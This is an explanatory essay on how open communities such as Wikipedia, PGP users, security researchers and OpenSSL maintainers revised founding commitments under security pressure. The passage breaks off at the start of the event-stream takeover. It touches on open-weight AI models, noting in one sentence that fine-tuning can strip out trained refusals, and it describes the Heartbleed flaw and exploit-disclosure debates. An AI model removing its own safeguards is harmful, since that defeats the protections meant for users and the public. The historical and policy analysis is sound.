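# How open technical communities revise founding values under security pressure

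## What these communities promised, and how to tell that a promise has changed

Open technical communities are groups, many of whose members are volunteers, that build software, networks or reference works in public and let outsiders use the results and often contribute. Well-known examples are the users and developers of PGP, an encryption program from 1991, the developers of open-source software, the operators of the Tor anonymity network, the people behind the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum, and the editors of Wikipedia. Each group made promises about how it would work and later faced a crisis in which keeping a promise looked dangerous. Some kept their promises, while others changed them by a vote, a founder's order or an edit to the code. Developers who publish AI models for anyone to download now face the same choice.

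### The promises and where to find them

A founding commitment is a rule or promise that a community named as part of its purpose from the start. Six such commitments recur: anyone may take part, no one has central authority, records are permanent, the code is public, use is unrestricted, and users may stay anonymous.

Open-source software has the most exactly worded promise. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten criteria that a software licence must meet. The program must come with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, and anyone may modify it and pass it on. A licence may not discriminate against any person or group. Nor may it restrict use in any "field of endeavor", so an author cannot forbid use in a business or in genetic research. The stated reason for this rule is commercial: "We want commercial users to join our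 community, not feel excluded from it." Dangerous uses do not come up, though the wording protects them too. The nearest thing to a security clause is a note on export controls, under which a licence may remind users of export law but may not include the restrictions in its own terms.

Wikipedia is the clearest example of the promise that "anyone may take part". Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, describe welcoming "unregistered editing", which means editing without an account, as a core principle of the site.

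The Tor network hides who is communicating with whom online. In its social contract, the Tor Project, which maintains the software, promises to build its tools without collecting identifiable information about users and never to put "front doors or back doors" (hidden means of access) into them. Its promise of openness is weaker. The project will keep its code open to outside checking "whenever feasible", except in rare cases where open development would endanger users. Boing Boing's *The Tor Project's social contract* (2016) praised the document but called "whenever feasible" weasel wording. Tor's members had followed principles they described as "more or less unspoken" for years before Alison, in *The Tor Project Social Contract*, asked them to ratify a written version by email, where a reply of "+1" was enough. A commitment can therefore be older than the document that records it, and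 the document may already contain exceptions that members had come to want.

Blockchain communities promise permanent records and no central authority. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers hold at once so that no single operator can rewrite an entry. Some members take permanence so seriously that when Ethereum reversed the transactions of a large theft in 2016, they stayed on the unaltered version, now called Ethereum Classic, as *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) recounts. The second promise is harder to keep in full, because somebody decides what goes into the source code. *SoK* (2018), a survey of blockchain voting systems, describes the source code as the one big central authority that even the most decentralised project still has.

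### Who can change the rules, and who can leave

Anyone may propose an edit to an open-source project, but it enters the official version only when a maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes, approves it. Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* that most projects begin with a single founder in charge and stay that way. Linux has kept its founder as leader, but Debian, a free operating system, began a transition in 1997 that led to annual elections.

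Members who dislike a decision can fork the project by copying the code and maintaining a separate version under their own rules. On a blockchain, forking the software sometimes also splits the ledger, which is called a "hard fork". Developers regard forking as a freedom they would rather not use. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) lists the usual complaints behind a fork: changes come too slowly or too fast, the governance is closed to outsiders, the licence gets in the way, or the technical direction is wrong. Whoever starts a fork also has to persuade other people to join, which is harder than copying the code. In every case on record when *SoK* appeared, people kept treating one of the two branches as the original.

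AI models fit this picture, except that new rules are much harder to apply to models already released openly than to future ones. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output, and anyone who has them can run the model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost, and it can remove refusals that the developer trained in. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. It need not be open source, since developers often keep the training data and code to themselves. Every download is a possible fork, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

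### Two kinds of pressure and four responses

An attack on the community is a security threat that harms its own members, infrastructure or records, as when a thief drains members' funds or a vandal fills an encyclopedia with nonsense. Misuse by others is the use of the community's tools to harm people outside it, as when a criminal hides behind an anonymity network. Many incidents are both. The difference matters because members who give up some openness to stop an attack protect themselves, while those who give it up to stop misuse mostly protect people outside the community.

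A community under either pressure can keep the commitment and absorb the harm, or look for a defence that doesn't change it. It can add a bounded exception, with limits on its scope, its duration or who may invoke it. It can replace the commitment with a different rule. Or it can keep the words and change their meaning, which outsiders most easily miss. In June 2006, after press coverage of new locks on some Wikipedia pages, the site's co-founder Jimmy Wales argued that openness depended on the whole process as well as on how many people could edit. That view may well be sensible, but it also allows Wikipedia to keep the phrase "anyone can edit" while adding many restrictions on who edits.

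The written rules alone are not enough to tell these responses apart. Noori and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of the governance files of 637 open-source projects and found that rules grow mostly by addition. For more than half of the projects, both versions date from the same day, so they provide little history. Among projects with versions from different days, the average number of kinds of role defined rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the number of kinds of action from 3.86 to 4.46, while the balance between "may", "should" and "must" barely changed. If security rules follow the same pattern, communities should add exceptions to a commitment far more often than they delete it. But the researchers studied only written rules, and they warn that these typically differ from the rules in use. A better test is to compare what a newcomer could do before and after the change, and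 to check whether anything ends the exception.

### Legitimacy, exit and voice

Legitimacy is members' acceptance that a decision was rightly made and binds them, which is a separate question from whether the decision was wise. Nobody can observe this acceptance directly, so the evidence has to come from votes, protest, departures, forks and continued use.

The standard framework for thinking about such signals comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) applies it to online communities. Exit means leaving, as when a customer stops buying or a member quits. Voice means complaining to management or another authority. Loyalty is the attachment that "holds exit at bay and activates voice", and Hirschman thought members were more likely to develop it if they had real influence or believed they did. He offered no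 formula for the right mix. Some kinds of exit weaken voice, for instance when the most dissatisfied members leave and they are also the ones who would have argued best. Other kinds strengthen voice by making the threat to leave credible.

A fork is an unusual form of exit because the people who leave take a complete copy of the project with them. Frey and Schneider class it with "entrepreneurial exit", in which dissatisfied users build the alternative themselves, and note that copying a program takes a single command. In principle, this should make leaders of open projects more attentive than managers of ordinary firms.

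Frey and Schneider also distinguish two kinds of voice. Affective voice is expression meant to move people, while effective voice has a binding result under a transparent procedure. They write, "If affective voice is the debate, effective voice is the vote." Members can protest a rule by sending angry messages to a mailing list or by voting to overturn it, but only the vote is binding.

Each signal can mislead. Continued use is the weakest, since people stay on a network they resent when everyone they need is on it. Silence may mean consent or fatigue, and a lopsided vote is little evidence of what people who never heard about it think. The signals are most reliable when several support the same conclusion.

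The evidence is also limited because the cases are few and people recorded them because they were famous. Noori and colleagues observe that research on how online communities change their governance has not moved far beyond individual cases. A few well-reported crises can show that a response is possible and how it came about, but not how often communities respond that way, because small projects that change a rule without a quarrel leave little trace, and those that fall apart leave even less.

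### A worked example: Wikipedia after the Seigenthaler hoax

On 26 May 2005 someone without an account posted a false biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired American journalist, on the English Wikipedia. According to the article, he had briefly been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Apart from a spelling correction, nobody edited the article until September. Seigenthaler described the episode in *USA Today* on 29 November, and the story spread through the national press.

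Wikipedia had promised that anyone could edit, with or without an account. Wales decided to restrict this and announced on 5 December that unregistered users would no longer be able to create articles, "as an experiment", according to *Article creation restricted to logged-in editors* (Snow and Ta bu shi da yu, 2005), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, *The Signpost*. Brion Vibber, the chief technical officer, turned on the restriction the same day. Some editors first learned of it from the news media. Unregistered users could still edit existing articles, and Wales insisted that he was not preparing to require accounts for everyone: "I am a firm believer in the validity of allowing anons to edit."

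The hoax hurt an outsider, but the main reason Wales gave was to lighten the load on the volunteers who check new pages, since unregistered users created most of the junk. He conceded that a determined hoaxer could simply register. Registering would also have hidden the hoaxer's IP address, the number identifying an internet connection, from the public. Wikipedia displayed that address beside unregistered edits, and a critic of the site used it to trace the hoaxer.

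A second restriction, semi-protection, was introduced the same month by a different route. The Signpost (2006) recorded that it went live after a poll showed almost unanimous support. Semi-protection lets administrators close particular pages to new and unregistered editors, so the exception was limited to those pages. The article-creation limit had a narrow scope but no end date, and critics complained that the "experiment" had no evaluation process or criteria for success, according to The Signpost's *Page creation for unregistered users likely to be reenabled* (2007).

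The limit on anonymous page creation had no expiry date, so it stayed in force by default. In October 2007 Greg Maxwell, the volunteer chief research officer of the Wikimedia Foundation (the non-profit that runs Wikipedia), announced a one-month trial of lifting it, with plans to collect data. Other editors objected that he had not consulted them. The formal discussion that followed reached no consensus, so the limit stayed, according to kaldari (2015) in *History of disabling anonymous page creation on English Wikipedia*. Removing the limit required broad agreement, even though one man had imposed it in a day.

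The next change came from the editors, who agreed in 2011 to try a stricter rule under which only "autoconfirmed" accounts, at least four days old and with ten edits, could create articles directly. The Foundation blocked it. By 2017 volunteer administrators were ready to impose the rule with their own filter, and the Foundation offered to study it instead, according to Kudpung (2018), an administrator who supported the change. The trial ran from September 2017 to March 2018. The summary page for Wikipedia's autoconfirmed article creation trial reports that new users' activity and retention were largely unaffected, that they moved their first attempts into draft space, and that fewer poor articles appeared. Opponents feared a flood of drafts for reviewers and trouble at training events, and some thought the rule a step away from "The Wiki Way", which lets people create a page as soon as they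 join. Editors voted 207 to 26 to make the rule permanent, and it took effect on 26 April 2018.

Wikipedia replaced its commitment for creating articles, first by a founder's decision and later by a vote informed by evidence. The vote is a much better sign of legitimacy, although the newcomers whom the rule holds back were unlikely to be among the 233 people who took part. Wikipedia kept the commitment for editing, and some evidence suggests it was right to. Hill and Shaw compared activity just before and just after 136 wikis on the commercial host Wikia suddenly began requiring accounts for any contribution. Low-quality edits fell sharply, but the large majority of the edits that the rule deterred were good ones, and even people who already had accounts contributed less. The comparison captures short-term effects, and many of the wikis were about games and television shows, so the results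 may not apply to Wikipedia. Still, restricting only article creation seems to have done much less harm than requiring accounts for all contributions.

People can still edit the English Wikipedia without logging in, but since November 2025 their edits have carried an automatic label such as "~2025-01234-78" instead of their IP address (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). Administrators and some other trusted users can still see the address, according to The Signpost (2025).

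## PGP stays public and the publication of flaws begins to wait, 1991 to 2001

Wikipedia's restrictions mainly protected the encyclopedia and its volunteers. Two other communities faced a harder version of the problem in the 1990s, because what they published could help criminals harm outsiders. PGP gave strong encryption to everyone, including people the police wanted to wiretap, and security researchers published flaws in software that millions of people were running. PGP's most vocal users refused to accept built-in access for anyone else, but after years of argument most researchers agreed to wait before publishing flaws.

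### PGP's release and the export investigation

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer and anti-nuclear activist, wrote PGP (short for Pretty Good Privacy) so that people could encrypt email and files on ordinary computers. He sent version 1.0 to a couple of friends on 5 June 1991, and it reached the internet the next day, as he recalled in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021). Until then, mostly large corporations and government agencies had used this kind of encryption, according to Johnson's *The Crypto Wars*. Zimmermann was worried about a Senate bill that urged makers of communications equipment to guarantee the government access to the text of messages. His essay *Why I Wrote PGP*, which opens with "It's personal. It's private. And it's no one's business but yours," served as the project's statement of purpose.

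PGP relies on public-key encryption. Each user has two mathematically linked keys, a public one to hand out freely and a private one to keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, so two people who have never met can write to each other without first agreeing on a password. Because public-key arithmetic is slow, PGP encrypts the message itself with a faster cipher and a random one-time key. It then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key and sends it with the message. To let a second person read the message, the program only has to encrypt the one-time key again with that person's public key, a step that was central to the 1997 dispute over PGP.

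Version 2.0, released in September 1992, let users vouch for each other's public keys by signing them, which vandals exploited in 2019. Zimmermann (2001) wrote in a note for the program's tenth anniversary that US Customs took an interest soon after the release. American law classed strong encryption software as a munition and made it a crime to export it without a licence. Investigators examined for three years whether he had broken that law, according to eWeek's *PGP Creator Zimmermann Moves On* (2001). Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on whether letting friends post the program online counted as exporting it.

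While the investigation was still open, MIT Press printed PGP's entire source code as a book. Export rules covered software on a disk, but the First Amendment protected books, and a reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The book had limited value as a textbook, since Zimmermann admitted in its preface that the code was not a good example of clean design and that later contributors had inherited "a misshapen crystal nucleus" from him. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version from paper and released it for use outside the United States.

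The government gave way first, moving most encryption software off the munitions list at the end of 1996 and lifting most of the remaining limits in 2000. Zimmermann believed that the investigation had made PGP more popular and helped end the restrictions. That is plausible, although American software companies that were losing foreign sales had also lobbied against the restrictions for years.

### The case for access

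The police had a serious argument for regulating encryption, because a wiretap warrant was of little use if nobody could read the intercepted messages. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of American policy, quotes a report in which the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities, unfettered by legal process". The FBI wanted products that would keep out a user's adversaries while allowing the police to decrypt messages in real time, and it argued for banning any product that couldn't do both. The FBI saw this as preserving a power that courts already supervised.

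One version of the idea was the Clipper chip, which the government proposed in 1993. The chip would have encrypted phone calls and attached a locked copy of each call's key, which officials could open with spare keys held by government agencies. Holding spare keys in this way is known as key escrow.

Opponents doubted both the officials and the engineering. Zimmermann told the Senate in 1996 that a democracy can elect bad people, who would then control whatever surveillance system their predecessors had built. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) set out the technical risks and costs. Its eleven authors included several of the best-known cryptographers of the time. The engineering argument applies even if every official is honest, because a store of spare keys attracts thieves and the extra machinery gives programmers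 more places to make mistakes. It doesn't refute the FBI's claim that some criminals would escape. The two sides disagreed over whether anyone could reduce that harm without exposing everybody else.

### The dispute over message recovery

Zimmermann's own company, PGP Inc., made the next proposal for a spare key, which employers would hold. A business that encrypts its files can lose them when an employee quits, dies or forgets a password. In October 1997 the company released PGP for Business Security 5.5, which let an employer designate its own recovery key. The software then encrypted each message's one-time key twice, once for the recipient and once for the employer.

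The feature also affected people outside the company. A patent naming Zimmermann as inventor describes adding a pointer to an employee's public key, so that a stranger writing to the employee would automatically include the company as an extra reader. Minow (1997), summarizing a *New York Times* report in *New PGP "Everything the FBI Ever Dreamed Of"*, explained that the company's mail server could also check that every encrypted message included the corporate key. Broiles (1997) tried the software for *PGP 5.5 CMR key examples, mini-review* and found that the recovery key appeared in the "encrypt to" box, where the user could see it but couldn't drag it out.

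Jon Callas, a senior engineer at PGP Inc., replied that the *Times* "got it flat wrong". In *What's really in PGP 5.5?* (Callas, 1997) he conceded that the company would have deserved the derision if it had built what the newspaper described. He accused the government of relabelling "key escrow" as "key recovery" to make surveillance sound like ordinary data backup. In his view, PGP's feature was real data backup and gave the government no key.

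Back (1997), a British cryptographer, called the product "basically a software implementation of clipper". He pointed out that both systems encrypt the message key a second time so that a third party can read the message. He suspected that people had protested less than they had against Clipper partly because they trusted PGP Inc. Others on the same mailing lists feared that once companies everywhere had installed such software, a law could simply require them to add a government key. One critical reply, *Re: What's really in PGP 5.5?* (1997), quoted Zimmermann's own words, "PGP does not stand for back doors", from his earlier complaint about ViaCrypt, a firm that had sold a version of PGP with employer access.

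Callas was right that it matters a great deal who holds the key, and that a recovery key the sender can see is very different from a secret one. But his defence was weaker against Back's objection, which was about what the software could be made to do later. Some participants proposed a compromise in which recovery keys would open stored files but never messages in transit, which would have met most of the business need.

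PGP Inc. kept message recovery in its own products. In 1998 the internet's main standards body published the OpenPGP standard so that other developers could write compatible software. The standard left message recovery out, keeping only a placeholder number for it, so people who wanted PGP-style encryption without the feature could use other software that followed the standard.

In August 2000 a German researcher, Ralf Senderek, published a flaw in the feature, by then called the Additional Decryption Key. An attacker could attach a recovery key to someone else's public key, and PGP would accept it without checking that the owner had approved. Anyone who encrypted a message with the altered key would also encrypt a copy for the attacker, who still had to intercept it. According to *ADK bug in PGP* (Zimmermann, 2000), the company released a fixed version within about 18 hours of hearing the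 news. The bug exposed people who had never asked for message recovery, which makes it a clear example of the risk the cryptographers had described. But one bug that engineers repaired in a day doesn't prove that safe recovery is impossible.

Another concession came from PGP's commercial owners. Zimmermann had sold the company to Network Associates, a larger security firm, and he left in early 2001 after new managers decided to publish less of the source code. The federal investigation had failed to bring about such a cutback.

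### PGP after 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September revived the argument over public access to strong cryptography. Ten days later, Cha (2001) reported in *The Washington Post* that Zimmermann had been crying every day and was "overwhelmed with feelings of guilt". Zimmermann disputed the claim about guilt in a signed statement, *No Regrets About Developing PGP* (Zimmermann, 2001). He wrote that he had re-examined his principles and still believed that strong cryptography "does more good for a democratic society than harm", even if terrorists could use it (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2001).

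He also told The Register (2001) that he had seen no evidence that the hijackers had used encryption, and that governments were failing to use the intelligence they already had. He thought that translating Arabic documents would help more than reading everyone's email. These points weaken the case that encryption controls would have prevented the attacks, but they don't establish his broader claim about good and harm, which nobody had measured and which would be very hard to test. Congress didn't require access, and PGP gained no government key.

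### Why researchers published flaws

Security researchers had begun the decade with the opposite problem, too much secrecy. A researcher who found a flaw would tell the vendor, the company or project responsible for the software, which could take as long as it liked to fix it. CERT/CC, a government-funded centre that passes reports between researchers and vendors, generally waited for a fix before publishing. In 1993 frustrated researchers started Bugtraq, an email list for full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw's details to everyone at once. Administrators could then protect their systems, and vendors had to explain themselves to angry customers.

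Researchers still complained about vendors after the 1990s. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, recounts that for more than a decade its researchers had let vendors decide when flaws would be published. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

Full disclosure also informed attackers, so researchers began to write rules for how long to wait before publishing a flaw. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. Under the policy, the researcher should publish if the vendor did not answer, but hold off if it answered and gave good reasons for needing more time.

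CERT/CC, which had favored secrecy, moved toward the same position. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Active attacks or an especially serious threat could change the date. According to Government Technology, CERT/CC still declined to publish exploits, the working code that takes advantage of a flaw. The 45-day rule remains on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* page.

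A year later the worms Code Red and Nimda, programs that spread between computers by themselves, caused extensive damage. Microsoft's security manager, Culp (2001), blamed the researchers. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* defined its title term as deliberately publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. Culp had good evidence that the instructions mattered, since the worms had used published techniques and in some cases identical code and file names. He also argued that administrators didn't need the details, just as nobody has to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin.

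Large companies and security vendors welcomed the essay, while nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* complained that Microsoft was blaming others for its own mistakes.

Culp noted that vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, sometimes a year before, and that few people had installed them. By Culp's own evidence, then, waiting for a patch before publishing would have done little to stop these worms. To keep the details from the worms' writers, researchers would have had to withhold them for good, a much larger sacrifice than a delay. Culp did have a point about the danger of disclosure. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research in which both disclosure and the release of a patch led to more attacks in the short run.

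### How a deadline works

A deadline is a compromise between publishing a flaw at once and trusting the vendor indefinitely. The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor in private and sets a date for publishing it. Until then, the vendor can write and test a patch in relative safety. The vendor can't gain by stalling, since the details will come out anyway and customers will learn that it had months to act. The threat works best when everyone believes the researcher will carry it out but the researcher seldom has to.

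Project Zero adopted a 90-day deadline when it began in 2014, after other organisations had tried different lengths. In June 2010 a Google engineer, Tavis Ormandy, published code for attacking Windows XP five days after telling Microsoft, and Google then suggested 60 days as a reasonable limit for critical flaws, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, chose about six months. Microsoft preferred "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", in which researchers and vendors work out a response together. Many people now use that term for arrangements that include a deadline.

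Google (2015) gave another reason for the 90-day deadline when it extended the policy to the rest of the company. It argued that attackers invest more in finding flaws than defenders do, so a skilled attacker often already knows about a flaw when a researcher reports it. If so, secrecy protects users less than it appears to, and each week of delay does more harm.

Under the rules Project Zero followed from 2021 to November 2026, the vendor of a product with a flaw reported on 1 March had until 30 May to fix it. If the vendor released a patch on 20 April, the team published the details on 20 May, which gave users 30 days to install it. If the vendor had no patch by 30 May and did not promise one within the next 14 days, the team published the details that day. If the vendor did promise one, the team could wait for it, but still had to publish the details by 29 June. For flaws already under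 attack, the limit was seven days.

Google Project Zero extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, whose fixes took 216 days. It also applied the rule to Google. On 3 November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* page listed six overdue reports, five of them about Google's Android software or Pixel phones.

### Whether deadlines speed up patches

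In the best-known study, from 2010, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang compared how quickly vendors patched flaws from the early 2000s before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The study did not test whether a deadline for publication has the same effect as publication itself.

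A later analysis of the data makes the result less certain. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) used 2,242 records, 2,081 of which ended in a patch. In the raw figures, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. The post suggests that the most dangerous flaws tended to stay private and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private reports took about 35% longer on average to patch. But that seems to be a misreading, because a positive coefficient in its statistical model means a faster patch, and the coefficients for private reports average out positive. The model also fits the data poorly, so it would be unwise to rely on it for either conclusion.

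*Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) examined actual disclosure deadlines of 45 to 182 days. It found strong evidence that the Zero Day Initiative's 182-day deadline sped up patches, and indirect evidence that 45 or 60 days might be impractical. In the first year of the 182-day deadline, the Initiative published 29 unpatched flaws, according to Dark Reading's *Zero Day Initiative*. The Initiative later cut the deadline to 120 days and said the change had helped reduce the time vendors took.

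Vendors seem to treat the deadline as a schedule. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of AI in vulnerability research (not the blockchain survey with the same short title), sampled 1,417 of the Initiative's advisories. For flaws that the vendor fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, below the 120-day limit. A deadline may prevent very long delays without encouraging vendors to finish early.

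Project Zero's record is better, but it has no comparison group. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under its deadline and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. It also saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years. Some of this improvement may have come from delaying fixes for other bugs, since the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. The evidence supports the view that deadlines help with slow vendors, but it doesn't show how much sooner deadlines make software as a whole safe, or which deadline length is best.

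### Shorter deadlines and earlier notice

In its first recent change, Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline but began in July 2025 to announce each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The announcement named the vendor and the product but gave no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that a patch often sits unused because the company that writes it supplies parts to other companies, which must then pass the fix on to their customers. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who has followed the dispute for decades, wrote in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

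The current terms, which date from 13 November 2026, are much stricter. Project Zero publishes 90 days after a report whether or not a patch exists, and it has dropped the 14-day grace period and the extra 30 days for users to install a patch. In the example above, the details would come out on 30 May in every case. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team will still make exceptions for flaws under attack, for details that others have already published, for vendors who ask for publication and, rarely, for hardware.

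The reason is AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that language models have made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. The schedule is gradual because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users while companies were still improving their methods, and that some might give up on meeting the deadline.

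Vendors still fix many flaws too slowly. Of the 57 reports that Project Zero listed as closed for 2026 by early November, vendors had fixed 36 within 60 days and only 19 within 30. These figures probably overstate vendors' speed, because they leave out the reports that were still open.

The AI company Anthropic will cut its deadline for publishing flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with those it reports from 1 January 2027, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. It also admitted that some serious flaws had passed the old deadline without publication, and gave those maintainers another 30 days. Maintainers have less reason to meet a deadline that passes without consequence, so the shorter deadlines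 will have little effect unless Anthropic enforces them.

The data don't yet show that attackers have sped up. Among flaws added to a list of known attacks within 90 days, *SoK* found a median gap of two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. But a gap that short has little room to shrink, and the measure doesn't cover flaws that attackers find and keep secret.

### Why researchers accepted delay and PGP users rejected access

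The simplest explanation is that a delay ends. Researchers who waited 45 or 90 days still published, so the commitment to make flaws public survived with a time-limited exception. A recovery key has no such limit, because whoever holds it can keep opening old messages for as long as copies exist. Staged release of AI models also involves a delay, but its end depends on evidence rather than a set date.

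Control probably mattered just as much. A researcher who waits keeps the report and can publish it if the vendor stalls. PGP users who accepted an extra key would have had to trust whoever held it, and would have had no comparable recourse if that trust proved misplaced. This helps explain why many researchers rejected Culp's essay in 2001 but tolerated deadlines. He had asked them to stop publishing exploit instructions altogether, while a deadline left the final decision about publication with them.

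The two concessions also helped different people. Researchers and their employers benefit when vendors can patch a flaw before attackers learn of it, because they run the same software as everyone else. Police access would mainly have helped crime victims outside the community, while PGP's users would have borne the risk. The users' refusal may still have been wrong, because those victims had no say on the mailing lists.

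A less flattering explanation for the delay in publishing flaws is that researchers had a financial interest in waiting. By 2001 many worked for security companies that wanted good relations with Microsoft and other large vendors, and these companies were among the few that welcomed Culp's essay. Business interests also pushed PGP towards message recovery, which many of the company's corporate customers presumably wanted, and the feature stayed in its products despite the protests.

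Neither community voted on its changes, so the evidence of their legitimacy comes from what members argued and whether they left. PGP's critics got a standard without message recovery, and developers built other programs on it. Some researchers never accepted the new norms on Bugtraq, and in July 2002 they started Full Disclosure, a rival list with lighter moderation. Joining it required little sacrifice because they could still read Bugtraq.

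## Open-source maintainers after Heartbleed, 2014 to 2024

Deadlines for publishing flaws work only if somebody looks for flaws and somebody else has time to fix them. Open-source developers long believed that openness would attract both kinds of people. The programmer Eric Raymond gave the idea its best-known form in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people read the code, one will notice a bug and another will know how to fix it. Developers also believed that a project should judge contributors by their code, not by who they are.

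Some projects went far in applying the second belief. In Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, anyone interested could become a committer "without a fuss", according to *The other side of forking and pull requests* (2013). Committers can change the official code directly. Also in 2013, the programmer Felix Geisendörfer advised maintainers to give commit access to people who sent them decent changes. A developer who took this advice called it "totally mad and irresponsible" on shkspr.mobi, but reported that it had worked really well.

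Between 2014 and 2024, two accidental flaws and two deliberate takeovers put both beliefs in doubt.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the other end is still there by sending a short message and stating its length. The other computer then sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a one-byte message, claim that it was far longer, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. Each request could reveal up to 64 kilobytes, according to OpenSSL's *SECADV 20140407* (2014), and the contents might include passwords or the site's private keys.

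The Heartbleed fix added two length checks. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* describes how the program must first confirm that the received record is at least 1 + 2 + 16 bytes long, and then that 1 + 2 + the claimed length + 16 bytes is no more than the record's size. The 1, 2 and 16 bytes are for the message type, the length field and padding, respectively. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that an estimated 24 to 55% of popular encrypted websites had been open to the attack.

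The code containing the Heartbleed bug had been public for two years when Google and a security firm, Codenomicon, found the flaw. Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, pointed out in an essay carried by Zeus News that the team had reviewed the code, that multinational companies and government agencies used it, and that any academic who spotted the bug would have been proud to publish it. He thought the real mystery was why such a bug "hasn't happened more often".

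OpenSSL's foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations, a widely quoted figure that is often mistaken for its total income. Most of its income came from contract work at $250 an hour. The shortage of developers was a tighter limit than money, and Marquess had about $100,000 in signed contracts that no qualified developer was free to work on. Only one member of the team, Stephen Henson, had no outside job, and clients paid for new features far more often than for reviews of old code. After Heartbleed, about 200 people donated a total of roughly $9,000. Marquess wanted companies and governments to pay for at least six full-time developers.

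Within three weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit backed by technology companies, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund neglected projects. Each company that joined pledged $100,000 a year for three years, according to Adweek's *Major Tech Companies Form Anti-Heartbleed Initiative*. InternetNews' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported that the total had reached $5.4 million by the end of May. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced that OpenSSL would get two full-time developers and a security audit. Donations paid for two more developers.

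OpenSSL also tightened its rules for accepting code. From July 2014, a core team member had to review and approve every submission. From 2017, two committers had to approve it, including one from the project's management committee. Although this made it harder to get code into OpenSSL, far more people did so. Walden found that 51 people had changes accepted in the 16 years before Heartbleed and 554 in the five and a half years after it. These figures overstate the growth, since 331 of the 554 contributed only once, and the project's move to the code-sharing site GitHub probably made outside contributors easier to count. But the monthly number of changes also more than tripled.

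With more people reading the code, developers and researchers reported 91 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016, compared with about four a year before that. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed. This is decent evidence for Raymond's idea that more readers find more bugs, with the large qualification that many of the readers had to be paid. It is weaker evidence for the review rule, because the rule, the money and the publicity all arrived at the same time.

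Some developers forked OpenSSL instead of repairing it. Developers of the OpenBSD operating system started LibreSSL to improve the security and quality of the code, and Google started BoringSSL to support Android and its Chrome browser. OpenSSL continued to attract contributors despite the forks.

### The event-stream takeover

The next shock was a deliberate attack through event-stream, a small package on npm, the main public store of JavaScript code. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues report in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* that programmers downloaded the package about two million times a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had lost interest in it. In 2018 a stranger using the name "right9ctrl" offered to take over, and Tarr agreed.

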